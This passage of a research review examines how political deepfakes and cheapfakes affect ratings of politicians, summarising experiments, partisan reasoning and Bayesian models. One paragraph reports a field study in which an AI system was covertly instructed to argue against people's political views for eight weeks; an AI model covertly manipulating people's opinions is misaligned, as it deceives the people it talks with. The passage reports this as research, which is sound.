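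Dan's use of several scripts makes the result more trustworthy. Suppose video's advantage over text varies between scripts with a standard deviation of 5 points. An experiment with one script would then typically misjudge the average advantage by about 5 points, even with a million participants, because they would all be reacting to the same script. With three scripts, the typical error falls to about 3 points (5 ÷ √3). But extra scripts reduce overestimates and underestimates alike, so they do not explain why Dan found a gap where others found none.

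The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Most of the null results concern credibility, while Dan measured reputation. In the von der Leyen experiment, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies*, participants found a highly realistic deepfake much more credible when its content was plausible, but the implausible deepfakes did more to discredit the politician. An experiment that measures only credibility could miss this kind of harm. However, the Irish experiments measured voting intentions and found no consistent advantage for video.

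The target's fame therefore looks like the best explanation. Both studies used several invented scandals and asked for ratings of the politician, but Barari and colleagues targeted Warren, a former presidential candidate, while Dan's politician did not exist. This explanation remains an inference, because the fakes may also have differed in quality and the experiments did not randomly vary fame while holding the scandal constant. If it is right, fake videos threaten candidates in obscure local races more than national leaders, because voters in those races may never have heard the candidate speak.

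### What AI changes if each fake is no stronger

Making a cheapfake requires real footage that is already close to the lie. The spliced von der Leyen clip was possible only because she had once said on air that Christian refugees were welcome. Slowing Pelosi's speech could make her sound drunk, but it could not show her taking a bribe.

AI removes that limit. In the 2026 midterms, Republican campaigns and their allies used it to show opponents alongside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). The news agency AFP found videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, that appeared to show Ukrainian soldiers deserting.

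In wars, old footage can often serve the same purpose as an AI-made fake. *The visual nature of information warfare* describes widely shared videos that had false descriptions but actually showed a Russian bombing of Ukraine in March 2023. AI helps more when the lie is about a particular person doing a particular thing, because there is rarely similar footage to relabel.

AI can fake a wider range of scenes, which also allows more outrageous lies. Implausible deepfakes were found to discredit politicians more than plausible ones, which suggests that these lies could do more harm even if fewer people believe them. AI could therefore make fakes more damaging by changing what they show, even though a deepfake and a cheapfake with the same content do about equal harm.

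AI saves little money compared with cheapfakes such as slowed-down clips, which have long cost almost nothing to make. It saves more on scenes that a campaign would otherwise have to stage with actors or lookalikes, and on voices that would otherwise require an imitator. Bonn (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads*, describes the AI-generated ads of the 2026 midterms as cheaper than conventional ones.

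Lower costs should mean more fakes, and AI-made political ads have multiplied. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that campaigns spent this sum on 220 ads in the 2026 midterms, after spending virtually nothing on such ads in the previous election cycle. That is more than $600,000 per ad. If AI has made production cheap, most of this money probably paid for airtime, which AI does not make cheaper. A campaign that can produce a hundred ads in a day still has to pay for people to see them.

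A fake posted on social media may not reach many people. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) examined synthetic images from that campaign. Most came from accounts with few followers and reached small audiences, and accounts with large followings shared few of them. By contrast, the slowed Pelosi clip, a crude edit, had 2.8 million views in under a week.

European fact-checkers' records do not show AI crowding out other kinds of falsehood either. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025), which collects their work, found that 210 of their 1,722 articles in October 2025 concerned AI-generated content. That share, 12%, was a record at the time. EDMO (2026) counted 211 such articles out of 1,253 (17%) in February 2026. In June, it counted 210 out of 1,361 (15%).

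AI's share of the articles rose because fact-checkers published fewer overall, while the number about AI hardly changed. Fact-checkers can write only so many articles, so the count may understate the growth in AI fakes. But the June figure probably includes articles about a craze for AI-generated videos of football fans at the World Cup, which had little to do with politics.

Cheapfakes have been more common than deepfakes where researchers have counted them separately. The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs cites a study that found 14 political cheapfakes and 5 deepfakes on four social media platforms in Denmark. CIVICUS cites Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, head of the policy research group Tech Global Institute, as saying that voters in poorer countries see far more cheapfakes than advanced deepfakes. These counts will quickly become outdated as AI generators improve.

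Many people who could make deceptive deepfakes choose not to. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) studied the use of AI in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024. Influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, because they wanted to limit their legal and reputational risks. AI makes fakes easier to produce, but it doesn't reduce the consequences of being caught.

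Anonymous accounts have less reputation to lose. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, synthetic clips and images drew hundreds of millions of views, according to DigiconAsia. Some showed missile strikes on Tel Aviv and a burning Burj Khalifa in Dubai.

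## How much do they change views of a politician, and for how long?

Most experiments have measured only the immediate effect of a deepfake on people's views of a politician, so they can't show whether any harm lasts. Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found that all of them measured responses straight after the deepfake, with no follow-up. None measured real behaviour such as voting.

Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) filled part of that gap with *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. In 2021, they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week, so their fakes are much older than the article.

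### Two fake speeches, three surveys

The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi apparently sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol that January, and suggesting that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech about protecting Dutch traditions from foreign influences. The researchers deliberately made both speeches contradict the politicians' public images (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). Voice actors imitated the politicians, and the videos had minor visual glitches.

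The researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the deepfake or a genuine political speech. They questioned participants at the start, two days later, and three days after that. Some participants saw the deepfake twice. Others got a warning beforehand or a fact-check afterwards, but neither restored the politicians' ratings.

In both countries, participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still dropped. The harm was limited to the person who seemed to be speaking, and Americans who saw the fake Pelosi did not become more favourable to the riot. Similarly, *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020) found that a deepfake worsened attitudes to a politician but not to his party.

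Ratings fell most among the politicians' own supporters. People who already disliked Pelosi or Buma hardly changed their ratings, mostly because those ratings were already about as low as they could go. This pattern is closer to changing beliefs than to deepening existing bias.

However, the result may depend on what the fakes showed. Both politicians appeared to betray the people who liked them, and Pelosi's supporters had the most reason to be appalled by sympathy for the rioters. A fake that matched what opponents already suspected might produce a different pattern. The choice of comparison could also have enlarged the gap among supporters. If a genuine Pelosi speech improved her supporters' opinion of her, that improvement would account for some of the difference.

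American participants who saw the deepfake twice thought even less of Pelosi, though they found it no more believable the second time. By the end of the week, the negative feelings had largely faded in both countries. Petrova reports the direction and timing of these changes but not their size.

### How a video can do harm without convincing people

Averaging may be part of the explanation. If a quarter of viewers believe a deepfake and lower their rating of the politician by 20 points, while everyone else recognizes it as fake and changes nothing, the average rating falls by 5 points. Average credibility can therefore be low, and the average rating can fall, without anyone being swayed by a video they doubted.

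Being fooled does not fully explain why fake videos influence viewers. Some experiments have looked separately at people who recognised the fake, and in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a fake confession influenced judgements of guilt even among viewers who said they knew it was fake.

Fluency, the ease of taking in a video, is a poor explanation for the damage to Pelosi and Buma. It works by raising belief, and participants found the deepfakes hard to believe however often they saw them. Hameleers and colleagues had suspected that the fluency of a realistic video would make their fakes more convincing, and that showing a fake twice would make its claims feel familiar and therefore true. Fluency might matter more for a fake with plausible words and no glitches.

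Someone who watches a synthetic video of Pelosi praising rioters may not believe it but still associate her with the riot, and may rate her lower as a result. If so, a second viewing should lower ratings without making the video more believable. This happened in the United States but not in the Netherlands, so the evidence offers only modest support for this explanation.

A video can also provoke a feeling that persists after viewers judge it to be fake. *Deepfake smiles matter less* reports an experiment in which people saw faces they presumed to be AI-generated. Participants processed angry expressions much as they would on real faces, but smiles had little effect on their immediate emotional responses. If the same applies to political videos, a deepfake made to damage a politician would keep more of its effect after being exposed as fake than one made to flatter them. However, faces shown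 on their own are very different from a political speech.

Hameleers and colleagues' results don't show whether feeling or association lowers ratings of the politician, since either would do so even when viewers disbelieve the video. Distinguishing the two would require measuring viewers' emotions as they watched and checking whether the angriest viewers changed their ratings most.

### Experiments with a stranger

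Viewers already had years of other information about Pelosi. Hughes, Fried and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, tested what happens when viewers have none. In seven pre-registered studies, they introduced 2,558 participants to "Chris", a stranger. Chris said very positive things about himself in one genuine video and very negative things in another, and each participant saw one version or the other.

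The researchers then made deepfakes that reversed the content. Some put Chris's genuine statements from one video into the other. Others used a 3D model of his head to show him making statements he had never made. The researchers also cloned his voice for audio recordings.

After watching or listening, participants said how they felt about Chris and how they would behave towards him. They also took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair someone with good or bad words, to detect attitudes they may not report. The table gives the gap, in standard deviations, between people who got the positive version and people who got the negative one.

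| What participants saw or heard | Stated attitudes | Implicit attitudes | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video | 2.60 | 1.37 | 1.74 |
| Deepfake video reusing his genuine statements | 2.24 | 1.16 | – |
| Deepfake video with generated statements | 2.35 | 1.36 | 1.70 |
| Deepfake audio | 3.21 | 1.41 | 3.06 |
| Deepfakes, among people who recognised them as fake | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.59 |

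Ratings of Chris differed by 2.35 standard deviations between people who saw the positive deepfake and those who saw the negative one, so the average person in the first group liked him more than about 99% of the second. The deepfakes were 91% as effective as genuine recordings at changing stated attitudes, with a confidence interval from 80% to 103%. They were 97% as effective for implicit attitudes and 98% for intended behaviour, though those estimates are less precise.

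Recognising the fake gave people almost no protection, and neither did knowing about deepfakes in advance. Participants who had known that such fakes were possible were nearly twice as likely to spot one, but 44% had not known. Even among people who both knew about deepfakes and recognised the one they saw, the gap in stated attitudes was 1.98 standard deviations.

This is some of the strongest evidence that a fake can sway people who don't believe it. But participants judged whether the recording was genuine after Hughes and colleagues had explained what deepfakes are, so some may have believed Chris while watching and become suspicious only after the explanation. Their attitudes would then reflect an earlier belief that they had not fully revised. In everyday life, too, people often learn that a video is fake only after they have reacted to it.

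Much of the size of these effects also comes from the study design. The table compares a very flattering recording with a very damaging one, while most political experiments compare an attack with something neutral. If each version accounted for half of the gap, the negative deepfake with generated statements would have lowered attitudes by about 1.2 standard deviations. That is still far larger than the effect of any ordinary political message.

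### Why familiarity limits the change

If a rating is the average of a viewer's impressions, a stranger is easier to damage than a national leader. A small extension of that model lets viewers discount a video they distrust. Suppose a viewer has *n* earlier impressions of a politician, which average to a rating of *r*, and the video alone would suggest a rating of *v*. The viewer gives the video a weight *w*, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (as good as any other impression). Then:

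new rating = (*n* × *r* + *w* × *v*) ÷ (*n* + *w*)

change in rating = (*v* − *r*) × *w* ÷ (*n* + *w*)

For Chris, *n* is zero, so the new rating equals *v* whatever the weight. Even a viewer who distrusts the video has no other information to use, which may be why recognising the fake made so little difference to opinions of Chris. Distrust matters more for a politician whom viewers already know. The next table shows how far the rating drops when the earlier rating was 50 and the video suggests a rating of 0.

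| Earlier impressions | Drop if viewers fully trust the video (*w* = 1) | Drop if viewers give it half weight (*w* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 17 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.5 |

Distrust reduces the drop by a third when viewers have one earlier impression, and by half when they have 49.

The same formula gives a reason for the supporters' reaction in the Pelosi and Buma experiments. The change in a rating depends on the distance between the earlier rating and the one the video suggests. If the video suggests 0, a supporter who starts at 80 falls eight times as far as an opponent who starts at 10, provided both know the politician equally well and trust the video equally. Motivated reasoning should make supporters trust the video less, but they would have to give it only about an eighth of the weight that opponents do for the two groups to fall by the same amount.

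People may keep their view of a president out of party loyalty as well as familiarity, so real opinions are not simple averages. Solomon, Madsen and Zulato (2025), in *Unmasking political deception*, had 261 people watch videos of both Joe Biden and Donald Trump giving speeches. Some saw genuine 2024 campaign speeches. Others saw deepfakes of the two men giving speeches written by ChatGPT or famous old ones, with Trump reciting Lincoln's Gettysburg Address.

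Trust, empathy and inspiration did not differ reliably between the real and fake speeches. Political affiliation accounted for 41% of the variation in how authentic viewers found Trump and 25% for Biden, while the type of speech accounted for less than 2% for either man. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Every group watched a video, so the experiment also cannot show whether the speeches changed opinions of either man.

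The Irish deepfakes in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* reduced willingness to vote for Simon Harris but not for Mary Lou McDonald, although both are well known. Familiarity with a politician is therefore at most one of several influences on a deepfake's effect.

### Larger than an ad, in the laboratory

On a scale from 0 to 100, the deepfake of Elizabeth Warren lowered her rating by 4.5 points, and the one of Ursula von der Leyen lowered hers by nearly 9. A typical 2016 campaign ad moved ratings by about 1.2 points.

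Much of that difference may have little to do with deepfakes. In the Warren experiment, the deepfake did not do significantly more damage than a real attack ad. Invented scandals are also more dramatic than most ads, so they might do more harm even in writing.

Effects in daily life may be much smaller still. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an AI system had hidden instructions to argue against people's existing views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, it had shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, which the researchers consider comparable to the effect of campaign ads on candidates' ratings. A single persuasive conversation had shifted attitudes about ten times as much.

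If deepfakes lost as much of their effect outside the laboratory, von der Leyen's 9-point drop would shrink to about 1 point, roughly the effect of an ad. This is a guess by analogy, since the AI system argued about a policy in text and did not attack a politician, but it is a reason not to treat the laboratory figures as forecasts. The effect of the negative deepfake of Chris, about 35 times as large as the AI system's, would probably shrink as well.

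### How long the damage lasts

The fading that Hameleers and colleagues observed fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that the effects of early contact with voters in ordinary campaigns usually disappeared. People asked about Pelosi straight after a shocking clip have the clip in mind. Several days later, they are more likely to think of everything else they know about her, and may have seen real news about her since.

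Ching and colleagues raised the opposite possibility, a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time. This can happen if viewers forget the reason to doubt a message, such as an odd voice or a warning, before they forget the message itself. Hameleers and colleagues' participants had plenty of reason to doubt the videos, so the conditions were good for a sleeper effect, but the harm shrank instead. However, their last survey came about five days after the first, and a sleeper effect might take weeks to appear.

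The Irish researchers also followed up with 300 of the participants, about a week later by Hedrih's account, and found no lasting change. They had already told participants that the stories were false, so the result is better evidence about the effect of correction than about the effect of an uncorrected fake.

A deepfake that lowers a well-known politician's ratings for two or three days could matter on the eve of an election but probably not much a month earlier. Repetition might prolong the damage, since two viewings hurt Pelosi more than one did. But the American participants had only two viewings within a week, and it is unclear whether more would have a larger effect.

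A little-known council candidate may recover from a fake more slowly than Pelosi would, because voters who first met the candidate through the fake have no earlier opinion to return to once they forget it. Hughes and colleagues did not test this, since they measured opinions of Chris only right after people had seen or heard him.

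## Do these videos mainly confirm what viewers already think of a politician?

Few experiments have compared a politician's opponents and supporters with enough people to show whether a deepfake changes minds or only deepens existing dislike.

Even a clear partisan difference in belief can be hard to interpret. When Barari and colleagues tested invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren, Republicans believed them more readily than Democrats did. Republicans may have wanted the scandals to be true, or their existing opinion of Warren may have made them seem likely.

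### Wishful thinking or plausibility

Republicans who believed the scandals because they wanted them to be true would be engaging in motivated reasoning. The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the theory in 1990. She distinguished people who want to reach a particular answer, such as that their party's leader is honest, from people who want the right answer, whatever it is.

The rival account is that nearly everyone wants the right answer but judges evidence by how plausible it seems given what they already believe. Doctors do this when they take a positive test more seriously in a patient with symptoms than in one without. A Republican who already thinks Warren is dishonest has the same kind of reason to accept a damaging recording of her.

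Viewers who judge a video by how plausible it seems should change their minds if enough evidence accumulates, while viewers who judge it by what they want to believe may not. But partisans should believe bad news about the other side in either case. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that an experiment can separate these explanations only if it manipulates what people want to believe, and that no experiment has yet done so cleanly.

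*The Fake News Effect* (2020) separates political bias from judgements of plausibility. Participants estimated politically sensitive facts, each time giving a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them that the real answer was higher or lower. Both messages were equally plausible to them, so plausibility alone gave them no reason to trust the source more or less. Participants nonetheless trusted it more when the message suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change. Motivated reasoning therefore affects some political judgements, but it is much harder to make opposing videos of a politician equally plausible to a viewer than opposing messages about a statistic.

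### Believing a video and being changed by it

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest to state in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a video appears to show a politician taking a bribe, and viewers think such a video is three times as likely to appear if she is corrupt as if she is honest. An opponent who already saw a 70% chance that she was corrupt has odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 7 to 1, or 87.5%.

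The same reasoning gives the chance that the video itself is genuine, with two simplifying assumptions. Genuine footage of a bribe can exist only if she is corrupt, and fakes are equally likely to appear either way. If *p* is the earlier chance that she is corrupt and *R* is the likelihood ratio, then:

chance that the video is genuine = *p* × (*R* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p* × (*R* − 1))

| Viewer | Likelihood ratio | Chance she is corrupt, before | Chance the video is genuine | Chance she is corrupt, after | Change (percentage points) |
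|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 3 | 70% | 58% | 87.5% | 17.5 |
| Convinced opponent | 3 | 95% | 66% | 98.3% | 3.3 |
| Supporter | 3 | 10% | 17% | 25% | 15 |
| Distrustful supporter | 1.2 | 10% | 2% | 11.8% | 1.8 |

The convinced opponent is the most likely to accept the video but hardly changes their view, because they already thought the politician was corrupt. The supporter thinks the video is probably fake, yet becomes two and a half times as likely to think the politician corrupt. The viewers who find a video most credible are therefore not necessarily those whose views it changes most. The first three viewers apply the same likelihood ratio, so a large partisan gap in credibility can arise without motivated reasoning.

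This one rule can produce all three patterns from the first section. With ordinary opponents and supporters, the gap between the camps grows only from 60 to 62.5 points, which is close to uniform persuasion. With convinced opponents, the gap shrinks from 85 points to about 73, which is conversion. If the supporters are distrustful and the opponents are not, it grows from 60 points to about 76, which is reinforcement.

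Motivated reasoning would produce a low likelihood ratio among supporters, but a low ratio does not prove bias. Supporters may have good reasons for suspicion, such as knowing that the politician's rivals have published fakes before.

### Partisans who reject genuine footage

In the Warren experiment, belief differed by party, but that alone is little evidence of whose opinion of Warren changed. Some of the experiment's other results also suggest that belief and attitude change separately. According to WashU, fake news worsened the feelings of people aged 65 or over more than those of younger people, though both groups were equally good at spotting it. People who knew more about politics were no better than others at recognising the fake scandal.

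Barari and colleagues then asked the same participants to sort eight news videos into real clips and deepfakes. They got about 55% right, according to Nieman Lab's account of an early draft. Accuracy differed little by party on the deepfakes but a great deal on the real clips.

Half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats accepted as authentic a genuine leaked recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal to Russia's president. Republicans were also more likely to accept a real presidential address in which Donald Trump urged Americans to take precautions against Covid-19, by 81% to 58%. In the early draft, 87% of Democrats but only 51% of Republicans believed a real clip of Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive wrong.

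Barari and colleagues attribute these gaps to motivated reasoning, but the gaps could also come from how plausible viewers found each clip. The Covid-19 address damaged nobody, and Democrats may have rejected it because it did not resemble the Trump they were used to seeing. Nieman Lab's article suggests that some viewers were also judging whether a clip was fair, since a real clip can misrepresent what a politician usually says.

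Another possible explanation is that Republicans were more likely to have seen the Obama recording before. However, the clips had appeared in both left-leaning and right-leaning media, so familiarity probably does not account for the whole gap.

Plausibility fits the deepfake results better than viewers' existing opinions do. Only 21% of viewers recognized a short deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan during a debate, while 89% recognized one of Trump announcing his resignation before the election. Many Democrats would presumably have welcomed that news. Yet even if Democrats made up two-fifths of the viewers and everyone fooled was a Democrat, nearly three-quarters of the Democrats would still have rejected the video.

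The lack of a partisan gap on deepfakes may partly reflect which deepfakes the researchers chose. Neither party has much reason to believe or doubt a dull remark about tax. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its 632 American participants watched real or AI-generated videos for or against an invented housing measure, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all identified the deepfakes only 15% to 19% of the time. But its researchers deliberately chose a subject that would not arouse strong feelings, so partisans had little to defend.

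Their experiment also sorted people beforehand into those for, against and undecided, which is a good way to look for reinforcement. But the researchers measured how far each person's opinion moved and ignored the direction, so a voter who became firmer and one who changed sides could get the same score.

Partisans also doubt genuine still images. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,800 people judged whether political images from social media were made with AI. They labelled 59% of the images as AI-generated, though only half were, and identified 82% of the AI images correctly but only 64% of the authentic ones. They often misjudged authentic images that conflicted with their politics.

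The genuine-footage results do not directly fit any of the three patterns, because the researchers asked whether the clips were real, not how people's views of the politicians changed. They do suggest one way supporters might avoid being persuaded, since someone who mistakes a damaging recording for a deepfake has less reason to think worse of the politician in it.

### Plausible fakes and outlandish ones

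In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) tested deepfakes that varied in plausibility. In July 2022, they randomly assigned 601 Americans to watch either a genuine speech by Nancy Pelosi or one of three deepfakes based on the same footage. In the plausible deepfake, she called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together, as she had often done. In the two implausible ones, she attacked her own party or expressed sympathy for Republicans.

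To avoid raising suspicion, the researchers asked participants only to write down their thoughts. They then sorted the replies by whether the participant believed the video was real.

| Reply | Plausible deepfake | Implausible deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the video as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted that it was authentic | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Was sure that it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |

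The remaining replies did not address authenticity. Viewers of the implausible deepfakes often objected that Pelosi's words did not match her known views. Viewers who distrusted the plausible one mostly thought the real Pelosi was being insincere. One said she seemed to be reading a script.

Dislike of a politician can make a fake video of them less believable as well as more believable. One participant wrote of Pelosi, "I don't believe for a second that she would say something like this," and added that she had no respect for Trump. This viewer rejected a video that might have improved their opinion of her.

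The researchers also looked for motivated reasoning in the replies. They classed 36.2% as motivated by accuracy, meaning the writer gave reasons why the video was or was not authentic. They classed only 4.1% as defensive, such as rejecting the video out of dislike for Pelosi.

This probably understates motivated reasoning. Few people would write that they rejected a video because it was unwelcome, and those who did reject it for that reason might sincerely believe the lip movements were the reason.

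Party made no statistically significant difference to whether people recognised a deepfake, but the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect. The estimated odds differed roughly threefold, with so much uncertainty that this could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that plausibility matters, but they only weakly support the conclusion that partisanship does not.

Plausibility also mattered in a Dutch study, *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes*, where a politician's forged speech carried a radical right-wing message. Participants were more likely to doubt the speech because it was so far from reality than because of technical glitches.

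Plohl, Smrke and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Deception*, report that 43.5% to 60.4% of people recognized deepfakes as fake when they were badly made and contradicted the speaker's real position. Only about a third recognized well-made ones that matched the speaker's position. Because quality and message changed together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Plohl and colleagues also developed a questionnaire that separates trust in a deepfake's content from trust in its presentation. More conservative participants trusted the content more, but not the voice, face or lip movements. This is consistent with politics affecting whether people find a message plausible but having little effect on their ability to notice flaws.

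How plausible a statement seems may matter less when the speaker has authority. Researchers at HSE, a Russian university, studied brain responses to audio deepfakes and found that people tended to trust an authoritative speaker's latest opinion even when it contradicted the speaker's earlier position or the listeners' own views. Politicians change their minds, so a contradiction does not always mean a recording is fake.

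*Bayesian or biased?* compares people's political beliefs after they saw new evidence with the beliefs that Bayes' rule recommends. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the recommended beliefs. This counts against another argument for motivated reasoning, that clever people might be better at explaining away unwelcome evidence, in which case the most analytical people should show the most partisan bias. It does not rule out motivated reasoning in general.

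Bayes' rule helps explain why the implausible deepfakes in *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* discredited the politician more, even though they were less credible. A call for cooperation from someone who often makes such calls has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so viewers who fully believe it still learn almost nothing new. An extreme statement would reveal a lot about the politician if it were real, so even viewers who think it is probably fake may change their minds a little.

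A fake that simply confirms a politician's reputation tends to be easy to believe but to have little effect on viewers' opinions. To change many minds, a fake has to surprise people without making them suspicious.

### A fake made for Christian voters

Microtargeting means using information collected about people to choose which political messages to send them. It might make a deepfake more effective by directing it at the people it is most likely to upset. People pay closer attention to messages that concern them personally, and attention can make a message more persuasive. But targets who support the politician also have the strongest motive to explain the video away.

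*Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes* reports an October 2019 test of this question with 278 Dutch adults, about half of them Christian. The researchers made a deepfake of a television interview in which a leading politician from the CDA, the Dutch Christian Democrats, seemed to joke, "as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." Participants saw either this deepfake or the original interview. The Christians represented a microtargeted audience, and the non-religious participants an untargeted one.

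The next table gives the politician's average rating on a scale from 1 to 7. The groups overlap because some are defined by religion and others by voting record. The figures for Christians are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

| Group | People who saw the deepfake / original | Rating after the original | Rating after the deepfake | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-religious | 73 / 67 | 4.62 | 4.15 | 0.47 |
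| Christian | 72 / 66 | 4.60 | 4.49 | 0.11 |
| Had not voted CDA in the past five years | 107 / 109 | 4.54 | 4.12 | 0.42 |
| Had voted CDA | 36 / 24 | 4.95 | 4.89 | 0.06 |
| Had voted CDA and prayed at least weekly | 14 / 10 | 5.43 | 4.72 | 0.71 |

The researchers expected the deepfake to work best on Christians, but it worked better on people with no religion. It hardly changed how people who had voted for the CDA, the politician's party, rated the politician, which the researchers attributed to motivated reasoning. Taken at face value, this means the video reinforced existing views, since the ratings that changed came from people who had not voted for the CDA.

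However, the drops in the two groups of voters differ by 0.36 points, with a margin of error of about 0.54, so the true drop among CDA voters could be as large as the one among everyone else. People who did not vote CDA are also not necessarily opponents, since in a country with many parties they may still quite like the politician. Their average rating of him after the original interview was 4.54, above the middle of the scale.

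The results for devout CDA voters are instead consistent with conversion. Their rating of the politician fell by 0.71 points, and their rating of the party fell from 7.30 to 6.07 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently upsetting message may push supporters past a tipping point, after which they stop defending their side.

This result depends on only 24 people. The researchers also tested only for a drop. In a standard test for change in either direction, the drop in the party's rating would still be statistically significant, but the drop in the politician's rating would narrowly miss significance.

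The figures for the remaining CDA voters are another reason for caution. If the politician's rating after the deepfake fell by 0.06 points among all CDA voters and by 0.71 among the devout ones, it must have risen by about 0.4 among the less devout. A tasteless joke about the crucifixion is unlikely to have made them like him more, so chance probably produced much of the pattern.

The experiment also exposed a problem with measuring credibility. Of the 84 participants who explained in their own words why they found the deepfake somewhat unconvincing, only 12 said that someone had probably manipulated it. Others wrote that politicians in general are not credible. When opponents and supporters give a video different credibility scores, part of the gap may reflect how much they like the speaker.

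Other research gives microtargeting slightly more support. The same article cites a 2019 study by Endres of Democratic voters who agreed with the Republican candidate on some issue. Targeting them on that issue was associated with lower support for the Democrat. This was ordinary campaigning, and the voters really did disagree with their own candidate. A deepfake could create a false impression of such a disagreement, but only if the voters believed the video.

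### When supporters lose faith

The strongest evidence that these videos don't just reinforce existing views comes from *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. Ratings of Pelosi and Sybrand Buma fell most among their own supporters, so the videos changed these viewers' opinions rather than confirming them. With more than 3,000 participants, the study deserves more weight than the CDA experiment.

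The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pelosi's and Buma's opponents, like the convinced opponent in the Bayes example, could hardly think worse of them, but the non-CDA voters could still think much worse of the politician. A fake speech expressing sympathy for rioters also gives supporters a better reason to abandon a politician than a fake poor joke does.

The type of fake probably explains more. In their fake videos, Pelosi and Buma seemed to betray what their supporters valued, whereas the AI-generated ads of the 2026 US midterms mostly illustrated what opponents already said. A Republican learns nothing new from seeing a Democrat beside Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and many Democrats would not hold it against the candidate. Such a fake seems more likely to reinforce existing views than to convert anyone, though the effect should be small because opponents already have a low opinion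 of the candidate.

A direct test would randomly assign both types of fake to supporters and opponents of the same politician and measure how their ratings change. None of the experiments described here did this. The evidence that partisans believe videos that suit them is therefore much better than the evidence that such videos deepen their dislike of a politician.

### Who sees the fakes in the first place

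Outside an experiment, people choose whom to follow, and their friends choose what to share. If most people who see a fake video already dislike the politician, the video can mainly reinforce existing views overall, even if it would have affected supporters just as much.

Earlier research on other online falsehoods found audiences that already had strong political leanings. The CDA study's literature review cites a 2018 finding that false news articles mainly reached a small group with the most conservative online media diets. It also cites a study of Americans who interacted with Russian trolls on Twitter in late 2017, which found that they were already highly polarised and that the trolls had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

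Many deepfakes are also made for a friendly audience. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* describes a working paper on a database of political deepfakes, with a focus on the 2024 US presidential election. Most of the deepfakes were not made to mislead. Some were satire, and many were meant to improve a candidate's reputation. Flattering videos probably appeal mainly to people who already like the candidate.

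*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines online reactions to real and alleged deepfakes about Sudan. Commenters' politics affected their reactions far more than whether the footage was true. People who resisted a deepfake often did so because they disagreed with its message, not because they recognised it as fake. If disagreement protects people, the same viewers might accept an equally false video from their own side. Commenters are not a random sample, however, and the study could not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

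Someone who wanted to change minds with a deepfake would therefore have to show it to the politician's supporters, who are the least likely to share it or follow accounts that do. Paid microtargeting could reach them, but the fake would still have to be shocking enough to turn them against the politician and plausible enough for them to believe. In the 2022 Pelosi experiment, viewers most often doubted the statements that were most out of character.

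## Do they work by playing on stereotypes about groups?

A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are generally like, such as that migrants are criminals or that women make weak leaders. It is different from an opinion of one politician or party, so a voter can admire a particular female senator and still hold the stereotype about women, or dislike her only for her tax plans. A fake confession damages one politician, whereas an invented scene of migrants threatening a child damages migrants and need not mention any politician.

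Viewers may find a synthetic video easier to believe when it shows someone behaving as they expect that person's group to behave. A presenter's apparent ethnicity or sex may make a message more convincing, especially to viewers who share it. Invented scenes of a group's members may also harden viewers' opinions of the whole group.

Causal evidence that these videos work by playing on stereotypes is limited. The most direct test varied the ethnicity of an AI-generated presenter, and it tentatively supports only the narrow claim that a presenter's ethnicity can change viewers' estimates of how popular a cause is. Much of the other evidence consists of correlations or records of what parties posted, neither of which can show how the posts affected viewers.

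### Fakes that match a prejudice

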